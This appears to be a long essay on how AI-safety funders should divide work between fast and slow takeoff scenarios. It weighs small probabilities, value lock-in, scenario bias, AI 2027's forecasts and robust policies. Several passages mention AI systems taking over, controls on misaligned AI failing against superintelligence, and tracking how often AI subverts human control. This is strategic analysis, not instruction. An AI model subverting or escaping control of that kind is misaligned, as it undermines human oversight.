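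Suppose a fast takeoff has a 5% chance of happening, and a small group would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding its outcome. The group's overall chance of making that difference is 5 in a million, and one objection is that this is too small to act on. It is small mainly because the group is unlikely to decide the outcome even if a fast takeoff happens, and work on slow takeoff has the same problem. If the group had a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome of a slow takeoff, which is 95% likely, its overall chance there would be 9.5 in a million. Anyone who thinks 5 in a million is too small to act on will probably think the same of 9.5 in a million. The objection is therefore mostly a reason to leave this kind of work altogether, and it rarely helps a group choose between takeoff speeds.

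The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends acting on tiny chances in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). By fanaticism he means the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some large enough benefit at that probability would be better. One of his arguments starts by comparing a certain benefit with a 99% chance of a benefit ten times as large. Most people would prefer the gamble. Each further step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the benefit by ten, so after about 1,215 steps the probability is 5 in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than the certain benefit.

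Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step a slight loss of probability outweighs any gain in value, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has other strange results. For instance, what someone should do today could depend on how well life went in a distant time or place that the choice can't affect. He admits that fanaticism is hard to accept but thinks the alternatives are worse. A group with 5 chances in a million doesn't need to accept fanaticism, since it only has to weigh one modestly small probability against a very large benefit.

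Bradley Monton argues instead in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He lets each person choose the threshold. One of his examples is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. A person who always follows expected value must hand it over if the promised reward is large enough, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, and could needlessly end up poor.

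Whether the group's chance of 5 in a million is small enough to ignore depends on the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because such a man doesn't worry about it. The group's chance is 20 times smaller than that, so Buffon would ignore it. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and the group's chance is ten billion times larger. Someone can therefore agree with Monton about the mugger and still fund the group.

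The result of applying a threshold also depends on how people describe the possibilities. A planner could divide a 5% chance of fast takeoff into 1,000 detailed versions, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. By Buffon's standard, the planner could ignore every version, and would therefore ignore fast takeoff altogether despite its 5% chance. Anyone who uses a threshold needs a reason for grouping possibilities one way rather than another.

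Suppose 200 groups each add 5 in a million to the chance of a good outcome. Together they add about 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold. If each group applies the threshold to itself, all 200 stop work, though as a single organisation they would have thought the chance worth taking. Petra Kosonen discusses a similar case in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (2023). An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Together they would very probably succeed, but if every operator ignores the tiny chance, the asteroid hits. Kosonen studies how discounting small probabilities might work without assuming that it is right, and she argues that discounting doesn't undermine the case for giving priority to the long-term future.

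Her example makes a good case for applying any threshold to all the groups together when they contribute to the same result. This reasoning doesn't apply to the mugger, because other people handing over their wallets doesn't make the stranger's promise more likely to be true. But even if the whole field meets the threshold, that doesn't justify each group in it. If 199 groups are already at work, the 200th still has to ask how much it would add and whether it could do more good elsewhere.

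In practice, a small group should worry more about whether its estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome is accurate. One check is whether 1,000 groups of the same size could plausibly have about a 10% chance of deciding it between them. If not, the estimate is probably too high. The group might also do harm, for instance by drawing attention to a dangerous method. If, in a fast takeoff, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning a bad outcome into a good one and a 1 in 12,500 chance of doing the reverse, its net contribution at a 5% probability of fast takeoff falls from 5 in a million to 1 in a million. A slightly worse project would make it negative. A threshold for ignoring small probabilities would not reveal this, so the group needs people outside it to look for ways its work could backfire.

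## Detecting and correcting distorted priorities

A group can do all these calculations correctly and still choose badly, because its favourite scenario may have influenced its inputs. People who have planned for fast takeoff for ten years may rate it as likelier than the evidence justifies, overlook projects that would help only in a slow takeoff, or unknowingly assume a fast takeoff when arguing about something else. People who take gradual progress for granted can make the opposite mistakes.

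### When a scenario's assumptions spread to other questions

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people alive now may be able to set the values that guide civilisation for as long as it lasts. He compares society to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three claims behind this argument: that society is still fairly malleable, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends towards "early plasticity, later rigidity".

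AI matters to this argument because software doesn't age. MacAskill pointed out that an AGI could copy itself to new machines indefinitely, so rulers could give their goals to AGI agents that never die. If one set of values came to dominate the world, no rival would be left to displace it. He thought conquest might well be the most likely way for one set of values to become dominant.

Hanson reviewed the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, posted on Overcoming Bias in August 2022. He agreed with most of it but thought this argument depended on a local explosion. He argued that immortality doesn't bring conquest, since biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. He added that it doesn't keep values fixed either, because firms, cities and nations outlive their members but often change their values a great deal. MacAskill's argument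 therefore requires a power that keeps its values and also defeats everyone else. Hanson found only one scenario in the book that might produce such a power, which came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and involves a single AI quickly outgrowing humanity.

MacAskill wrote that the move to superintelligence "need not be ultrafast or discontinuous" to be dangerous, and that many AI systems, rather than one, could take over. Hanson replied that MacAskill hadn't tried to show how those other scenarios would lead to the same result. A funder can look for the same gap in other arguments, where an author says the conclusion holds without a fast takeoff but every route described in detail includes one. Shlegeris had a similar gap between his stated belief in slow takeoff and the projects he thought necessary.

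Hanson's point is that organisations and software change over time. The best reply is MacAskill's own, three years later, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and makes all military and police machines obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and sometimes reloads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The check answers Hanson's point if people can align the AGI in the first place.

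This plan still needs a dominant power, but MacAskill describes other routes that don't. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey. Verifying this would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. If defending a star system is far easier than attacking one, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. People could also design their successors, whether AI systems or children, to share the moral views of the day.

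| Route to lasting values | Needs one dominant power? | Needs a takeoff of days to months? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI outgrows everyone else | Yes | Yes |
| AGI enforces a dominant power's constitution | Yes | No |
| AGI enforces a treaty between countries | No | No |
| First settlers keep star systems because defence is easy | No | No |
| People design successors who share their values | No | No |

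If any of the last four routes would work, Hanson was wrong that the argument needs a local explosion. But he was partly right that it depends on speed. MacAskill assumes that AGI will drive explosive technological development, so that society develops many of these technologies within years or decades. He also expects an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into a decisive one. A takeoff that lasts years is slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, but still much faster than the change Hanson expects.

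To correct this distortion, a group can write down each important conclusion, remove the assumption of fast takeoff and see what is left. Probabilities make the check stricter. Suppose the group gives a local explosion a 0.5% chance and thinks there is a 30% chance that some set of values becomes permanent this century. The local explosion can account for at most half a percentage point of this. If the group can't describe other routes that add up to the remaining 29.5 points, its 30% estimate is too high.

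Remedies need the same check. MacAskill wants a long period of safety and open debate before humanity does anything irreversible, and he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson answered that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself make one set of values permanent, and that MacAskill had not considered this danger. The danger may be acceptable to someone who expects an AI to take over the world next year, but someone who expects decades of competition between many AI systems has much less reason to accept it. Here too, a strategy that assumes fast takeoff could do harm if the assumption is wrong.

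### Work left undone because it pays only in a slow takeoff

Suppose a funder's default scenario is a three-week takeoff, and it judges each proposal by whether it would help in that scenario. New laws, insurance rules and technical standards would hardly have time to matter, so proposals about them score badly. After a few rounds of rejections, people stop sending them.

Self-selection in the field may add to the problem. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson suspects that people who considered working on AI risk but found something better to do hold views closer to his than those who stayed. He also thinks that advocates have far more resources than sceptics. If he is right, many people who would propose work for a slow takeoff leave before applying for a grant, so agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than it looks. In his interview with AI Impacts, he suggested asking people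 who worry about AI what percentage of those who agree with them do so for the same reasons. A funder could ask its advisers this question.

A missing project isn't necessarily a mistake. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect other people to do a great deal of work if takeoff is slow, which is a good reason to leave some of it until later. But a group that has postponed work on purpose should be able to say who will do it, and whether those people will still be able to do it by then.

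Hanson's research on jobs would be impossible to do afterwards because it relies on ratings made at the time. A researcher in 2040 could still write a neglected essay about the law, but couldn't go back and rate the jobs of 2026. The ratings come from O\*NET, a database that divides American work into about 800 kinds of job. Over some 20 years, people rated how automated each job was from one to five. Hanson found that about 25 mundane variables predict half of the variation in automation between jobs, and that this hardly changed over the period. When a job became more automated, its wages and number of workers barely moved. If takeoff is slow, a break in these patterns could be an early sign that AI has begun to affect work in a new way.

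Hanson observes that most systems, like cars, fail often and on a small scale, and that people use those failures to make the systems safer. A record of AI failures is most useful if somebody starts it while the failures are small.

The best evidence of neglect so far is that in 2016 Open Philanthropy expected nobody else to fund Hanson's study of gradual AI, and that by 2020 the "Superintelligence" scenario had received much more scrutiny than competing scenarios. This is consistent with the complaint, but one grant and a remark about attention can't show how a whole field spent its money, and both are too old to describe its current spending.

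A funder could check its own record by asking two people who don't know its views on takeoff to read its last 100 grants and judge how useful each would be in a takeoff of three months, three years or 20 years. Suppose that 70 of the grants would help only in the three-month case and 30 only in the longer ones. If fast takeoff has a 5% chance, returns are logarithmic and the rest of the field divides its work the same way, this split is right only if others will later do about 13 times as much work on slow takeoff as the whole field now does on fast and slow takeoff combined. The funder may believe that they will, but if it has never considered the question, it probably didn't choose the split deliberately.

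Reviewers should include a takeoff of a few years because it is easy to overlook. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill asked listeners to imagine a century of technological progress in ten years. If everything since 1925 had happened that quickly, only three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, said that if leaders had had 24 hours instead of 13 days, they would probably have acted much more aggressively.

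MacAskill worries mainly that human institutions would not speed up along with the technology. He expects companies to start relying on AI advice quickly, and governments to take longer because of data privacy, procurement rules and doubts about legitimacy. Helping officials make good use of AI advice could therefore be very valuable in a ten-year takeoff. It would achieve little in a ten-day takeoff, and if AI spreads as gradually as Hanson expects, officials would have plenty of time to learn without help. A planner who considers only these two extremes could reject the project and overlook its value in the ten-year case.

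### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Each added detail makes a story less probable or leaves its probability unchanged. Yet a detail often makes the story more believable by supplying a cause. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

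The analysts' estimates had a geometric mean of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. Relations could also have broken down without an invasion, so the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate for them was more than three times as high. Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who reads a single AI scenario also has no other version to compare it with.

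Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked one group of people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and another to imagine that Gerald Ford had. He reported in 1978 that the first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did. He found a similar effect with the prospects of a college football team.

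In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler argued that people become more confident in a hypothesis after any task that requires them to treat it as true for a while. They begin to frame the problem, interpret the evidence and look for new information as if it were true. This is worrying for a research group whose staff may treat one scenario as true for years. But the experiments he reviewed used short exercises, so they don't establish how large the effect would be after years of work, or how much expertise would reduce it.

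Imagining an event can make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about an invented disease and imagined having it. Those given hard-to-picture symptoms judged themselves less likely to catch it. People may likewise underrate the chance of a catastrophe that builds up from hundreds of small disruptions, because it is much harder to picture than one machine taking over.

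Later work has found that the effect of added detail varies. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been politically active as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated a later version of the study with 1,032 participants and found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James. A funder therefore can't assume that every detailed scenario raises its readers' probability estimates, or apply a standard discount to correct for the detail.

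The wording of a probability question also affects the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in it also belongs to the first. When asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake. A group can likewise ask its staff to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many contain a fast takeoff, and how many of those contain a local explosion.

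Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, similarly recommend that planners list many possible risks before choosing any to work on, show probabilities as graphs, and let people draw random examples from a range of possible futures. In experiments on other subjects, graphs and random examples improved judgments of probability. Using these methods for AI is still only a proposal, and Davies and Roy-Stang suggest studies to test whether the biases work there as they expect. They also warn that vividness can distort priorities in the other direction. Nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity, so people may underestimate the chance of one.

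### What AI 2027 claimed and how it has fared

The best-known detailed story of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI, where he was a researcher. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027.

In the introduction to *AI 2027*, which BMann Consulting reproduces, Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained why they wrote one concrete story. They called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but thought it worth trying, as it is for the American military to play out a conflict over Taiwan. Describing the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Concrete predictions would also let people judge years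 later who had been right. When he announced the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo stressed that the team was highly uncertain and hoped only that the story would resemble reality enough to help people prepare.

These are good reasons, and Kokotajlo had some evidence that he could write scenarios well. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thought that a reader who didn't know the earlier scenario's date might take it for a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. But these reasons hold even if the story is unlikely, just as a war game can teach officers a lot about a war that will probably never happen.

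The AI 2027 team presented its scenario as faster than its central forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, although he still thought 2027 the most likely single year, and his colleagues' medians were later. Alexander suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Anyone who remembers only the title will have an earlier date in mind than any team member's median.

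The details are even less likely, because the story includes much more than the speed of takeoff. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, discusses some of these details, including how many AI companies there will be and what goals AGI will have. If the story's takeoff speed has a 20% chance of being right, its account of the AI systems' goals has a 15% chance, and the two are independent, then the chance that both are right is only 3%.

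The probability of a takeoff this fast is still 20%, because it could happen with different goals. Putting it at 3% or less would be just as wrong. A critic can make any forecast look absurd by multiplying together the probabilities of the details in one story about it. The probability of a fast takeoff is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that contain one, including the many that nobody has written.

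In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got between 58% and 66% when they grouped the predictions into categories, and a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately, which they thought was the worse measure.

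At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months instead of 12, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take even longer if they left out AI's own contribution to research, because computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

This is a respectable result for a scenario that its authors considered faster than most of the likely futures, but it would look much worse for a central forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, though they published enough detail for others to see how much the choice of average mattered. A more serious limitation is that the predictions for 2025 cover the period before AI takes over AI research. Checking them can show whether the scenario had the right starting speed, but not whether progress will later accelerate as sharply as it describes.

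The AI Futures Project has kept revising its forecasts. It released an improved model in December 2025, and in January 2026 it tried to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. It subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord analysed in 2026 had a median later than January 2029, while by November all the group's forecasters expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027. These forecasts concern different milestones, so the difference between them doesn't simply reflect a change of mind. Still, forecasts that move both ways are a good sign, because a group too attached to its own story would probably explain away any years of slow progress.

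However, readers may not follow the revisions. A funder can test whether a vivid scenario is influencing its staff's estimates. Before a planning meeting, it could give half of them *AI 2027* and the other half an equally detailed story of a 20-year takeoff, then ask everyone for the probability of a fast takeoff. If those who read *AI 2027* say 30% on average and the others say 10%, the difference comes from what they read. The funder could then have each half read the other story and ask again.

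Regular forecasts of measurable quantities provide another check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey by the AI Digest that asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, partly to track whether the world was moving towards something like *AI 2027*. A group that enters such a survey every year will have a record of its errors that doesn't depend on how convincing any scenario seemed.

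### Whether early alarm costs credibility

Hanson told AI Impacts that early warnings could make later ones less believable. He said some people had been warning of a robot disaster for 70 years or longer, and he expected the public to remember the concern of 2019 as one more cycle of hype and conclude that "the computer people exaggerate".

According to Hanson, an engineer who warns that a pipe in a power plant will break soon loses credibility each year that it doesn't, while one who says only that it could break and that somebody ought to fix it loses nothing if it holds. His interviewers said that most people in AI safety officially give the more cautious kind of warning, but Hanson doubted that experts could control what their fans say.

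He also conceded that caution has a drawback. Computer security experts give accurate, properly qualified warnings, but most firms ignore them because of more immediate business concerns. The noise about AI risk, on the other hand, had helped bring the subject money and attention. So a group that speaks cautiously to protect its credibility may still have no influence.

Concern about AI rose in the years after the interview. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. MIRI, which had warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, found officials and the public more receptive than it had expected. MacAskill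 told 80,000 Hours that when he attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, he thought they were too speculative to have much effect. He now considers that early work enormously influential.

Officials were not hard to persuade in 2023, even after 20 years of early warnings about AI. This counts against a simple version of Hanson's claim, in which early warnings exhaust people's patience. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just impressed many people, and such systems might have caused as much concern, or more, if nobody had ever warned about AI. Without a way to compare what happened with what would have happened without the early warnings, nobody can say whether they helped, did nothing or slightly delayed the response.

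Concern also doesn't always lead to preparation. In the 2025 interview, MacAskill agreed that the world was making only token efforts to prepare for an intelligence explosion. That could be because people discount the warnings, as Hanson would predict, but it could equally be because they have never heard them or nobody has told them what to do.

The period up to 2026 is an easy test, because few prominent warnings had named a date that had passed by then. Most of the damage Hanson fears would come after conspicuous failures. If 2027 ends without anything like the events of *AI 2027*, critics will have a memorable title to quote, even though the median forecasts behind it were later from the beginning. To tell whether this harms the field, an observer would have to check whether officials begin to dismiss new warnings by pointing to old ones.

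A group can reduce the risk by giving probabilities with its warnings and by publishing its failed predictions as readily as its successful ones. It can also say in advance what it will conclude if the predicted date passes without the event. If a group gave a 20% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 and put that figure in the headline, the absence of superintelligence in 2028 would not discredit its forecast.

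### When a gradual default hides a fast takeoff

MacAskill thinks he once made the opposite mistake. In 2019 he wrote an article doubting that the present is an especially important time. He reasoned that any particular century is unlikely to be the decisive one, and that technology had advanced at a steady rate for 100 years. Over the next several years he informally compared forecasts based on base rates and past trends with forecasts based on the mechanism behind a trend. He concluded that the forecasts based on mechanisms had done better on the spread of Covid in early 2020, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

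This is useful evidence from someone who changed his mind, but the comparison is not fair. MacAskill recalled the cases from memory instead of choosing them beforehand, and he says he wishes he had kept a formal record. At least three of his four examples are cases where rapid growth continued. A full comparison would also include bold forecasts that failed, such as the 50 years of predictions about space colonisation that Hanson mentions. MacAskill also says that superforecasters don't share many of his current views.

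The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, provides better evidence. In 2026 it reported that its median expert was probably underestimating AI progress substantially, judging by recent benchmark results. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* but apparently faster than the typical expert expected, so neither side can treat the other's error as proof that its own default was right. Benchmark scores can also rise quickly without AI speeding up AI research, so the underestimate supports short timelines more than it supports a takeoff of days to months.

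Assuming by default that AI will progress gradually can also lead people to watch the wrong things. Hanson recommended tracking AI's progress through data on American jobs, which suit the future he expects. But if AI systems first speed up research inside a few laboratories, wages and employment could look normal until the takeoff was nearly over. Hanson acknowledged that the data track AI's actual effects, not extreme possibilities. Someone who forgets that qualification could see little change in the data for years and conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

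Confidence based on what insiders think can go out of date. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was almost at human level. He took this as one of the best signs that there was a long way to go. By late 2026 Christiano, who had long argued for gradual progress, expected much faster gains within a year or two. Hanson's forecast of at least a century hasn't been tested, but anyone who accepted it because experienced researchers agreed should have become less confident when some of them changed their minds.

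The wording of a question can hide a disagreement too. One survey asked AI researchers when computers could do almost everything and when most people would lose their jobs. Hanson noticed that the dates given in answer to the second question were about twice as far away. He used this to argue that nobody should trust the shorter estimates, but it is an equally good reason to distrust the longer ones. A group that wants to know whether its staff really expect gradual progress should ask in several ways and discuss any answers that conflict.

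The clearest sign of a wrong default is a series of errors in the same direction. If a group's yearly forecasts are equally likely to be too slow and too fast, and the errors are independent, five forecasts in a row will be too slow only about 3% of the time. By the second or third such error, a group with a gradual default will probably have a good explanation for each surprise, such as an unusual model or a flawed benchmark. Each explanation may be correct, but the group will go on being surprised if it never changes the method that produced the forecasts. The same is true of a group that postpones its date for fast takeoff by a year every January.

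## Choosing work that serves several scenarios and deciding when to change the split

A group that distrusts its own forecasts can choose work that helps at any speed of takeoff. It can also decide beforehand what evidence would make it move people and money from one scenario to another. It still needs to estimate the probability of a fast takeoff, but an error in that estimate will then do less damage.

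### Sorting projects by what they achieve

People who disagree about takeoff still support some of the same work. Three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. All five want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and governments to build technical expertise. They also support research on alignment and on ways to control systems that may be misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will accelerate uncontrollably, but they agree that a rapid, secret rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

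This agreement doesn't show how much each kind of work achieves in each scenario. To find out, a group can imagine a three-month takeoff and a 20-year one and ask what the project would have changed by the end of each. It should leave out anything that other people would have done in time anyway. The result might look like this:

| Kind of work | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
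| Disclosure rules, outside audits and whistleblower protection | Useful | Useful if already in force | Outsiders need to know what laboratories are doing at either speed |
| Controlling systems that may be misaligned | Very useful | Useful at first | Controls may fail once AI far exceeds people |
| Aligning AI far beyond human ability | Some use | Very useful | Later researchers could do much of it, but only if they have time |
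| Releasing powerful models openly | Useful | Possibly harmful | Defenders get better tools, but nobody can recall a released model |
| Licences and other limits on who may build powerful AI | Possibly harmful | Useful | A few developers are easier to watch, but they also gain power |

These ratings are judgements, and some are disputed. *AI 2027* predicts that controls will work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to stay useful. The rating for fast takeoff also depends on when a measure would take effect. An audit law that takes four years to pass achieves nothing in a fast takeoff that begins in two years, so a group should rate a specific law with a likely starting date rather than auditing in general.

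### When a project that helps in both cases is the better choice

Suppose a broad project would do 3 units of good whether takeoff is fast or slow, so its expected value is 3. A specialised project would do good only in a fast takeoff, which has a 5% chance. If it would do 100 units of good in that case, its expected value is 5 and it is the better choice. If it would do only 50, its expected value is 2.5 and the broad project is better. The two projects have equal expected value if the specialised one would do 60 units of good in a fast takeoff.

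The broad project's value doesn't depend on the probability of fast takeoff, which is reassuring when people disagree about that probability, but the specialised project may still have a higher expected value. If a group finds 1%, 5% and 15% equally believable, the average probability is 7%, so a specialised project worth 100 if takeoff is fast has an expected value of 7, more than twice that of the broad project.

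The broad project also gets 2.85 of its 3 units from slow takeoff, where other people are most likely to do the same work later. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would do it in time, its value in a slow takeoff falls to 0.3 and its overall expected value to about 0.44. A specialised project worth only 10 in a fast takeoff would then be the better choice. So a group that prefers broadly useful work should check that others would not soon do it anyway.

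Some specialised work does harm in the other scenario. If the project worth 100 in a fast takeoff did 3 units of harm in a slow one, its expected value would fall from 5 to 2.15, and the broad project would again be the better choice. Even a small harm in a slow takeoff matters because that scenario is so much more likely in this example. Supporters of licences for AI developers should therefore take seriously even a modest risk that licences would concentrate power, even if they think licences would be invaluable in a fast takeoff.

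### Planning with several scenarios and no default

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations develop the most advanced systems. In one future AI stops improving much, and in another a few American companies dominate. The set also covers competition between countries and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. The aim is to show policymakers how each set of assumptions leads to different problems, without treating any one future as the default or predicting which will happen.

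Each future has more than one ending, which shows that slow progress isn't always safe. In "The Plateau", a shortage of good training data slows AI progress and funding becomes scarce. In 2027 the leading company gambles on one last enormous training run. In the happier ending, the run brings only modest gains, and by 2029 cheap open models have made AI an ordinary tool. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases an equally capable model with safeguards against misuse. Within months a research collective breaks the safeguards, and hackers use uncensored copies to attack shops, transport networks and local governments.

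Open release works well in the first ending and badly in the second, although both begin with the same slow progress. The table above doesn't show this difference because it has only one column for slow takeoff. A planner could instead test each project against every ending, and look especially closely at projects that help in some and do harm in others.

Having several scenarios doesn't tell a planner how much weight to give each one. If a planner weights five scenarios equally and one is a fast takeoff, it gets 20% of the weight, even if the planner thinks it has a 5% chance. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns that planners with several scenarios can also become attached to one of them. It cites Nancy Kanwisher's claim that 90% of the nuclear-war scenarios used in 1960 at RAND, an American research institute, began with a surprise attack on the United States,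 which was very unlikely. Kanwisher argued that planning for such an attack led to keeping weapons ready for instant launch, which made accidental war more likely.

One way to reduce this risk is to have one group write the scenarios and another estimate their probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team describe possible AI catastrophes in detail and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial, but a small group could try it with little effort by asking staff who didn't write its scenarios to estimate the probabilities.

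### Policies that hold up if the forecast is wrong

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against weighing AI scenarios by probability. They say a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. Nobody has either for an AI catastrophe, so the published figures are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them proved wrong.

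They call their strategy resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Many of the measures they favour are "no regret" policies, which should help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, building early-warning systems and requiring developers to report accidents.

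Other measures, such as encouraging competition and open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. They reject limits on who may build powerful AI, partly because many products would then depend on a few models, so a flaw in one could affect every product built on it. They don't think a compromise would work, because the best defence against one danger can make the other worse.

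It is hard to choose among these riskier measures without at least an implicit probability. Suppose open models do 3 units of good in a slow takeoff and 50 units of harm in a fast one. Releasing them is worthwhile only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 5.7%. A government that accepts those figures and supports open release is acting as if the chance is below that threshold. The no-regret policies avoid this difficulty, though a government still has to decide how much to spend on them.

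Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents think these policies are too weak for a fast takeoff. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, accepts that auditing and monitoring would help while AI is close to human level and could buy time to find something better. But it compares using them against a superintelligence to using ordinary computer security against the Israeli intelligence service. A strong password will stop a petty criminal but not a determined state, which can find another way in. Intelligence agencies also have to make sure that their own agents are loyal, and alignment is the equivalent for AI.

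The AI Futures Project also objects to giving catastrophic misalignment less priority for being "speculative", a word Narayanan and Kapoor use to mean that the true risk might be zero. In early March 2020, some people took the same view of Covid because nobody had yet proved that it would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China. The comparison shows the danger of waiting for proof, but Covid is only one case where the alarm was justified, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which was unfounded.

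The no-regret policies are just as worthwhile despite this objection, but a field that funded nothing else would be badly prepared for a fast takeoff, since nobody would be working on how to align AI far beyond human ability. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, by a critic who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about AI, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences have to improve as fast as attacks do.

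In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and partly blame a sluggish federal government in the United States. If resilience policies take years to adopt, they may not be in place when a fast takeoff begins, so a group should rate them lower in that scenario.

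### Fixing the signs in advance

A group that wants to be ready to change course needs to decide in advance what would make it change, and write this down as a rule. The rule should specify what sign the group will look for, who will measure it and by what date, and which grants or staff will move if it appears. It should also give the probability of seeing the sign in a fast takeoff and in a slow one. Having a written rule makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests quantities to track, including how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert human control.

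Suppose a group gives fast takeoff a 5% chance and then sees a sign that is four times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. The odds of fast takeoff rise from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, fast takeoff's share of the field's effort should also rise from 5% to about 17%, or from 15 people to 52 in a field of 300.

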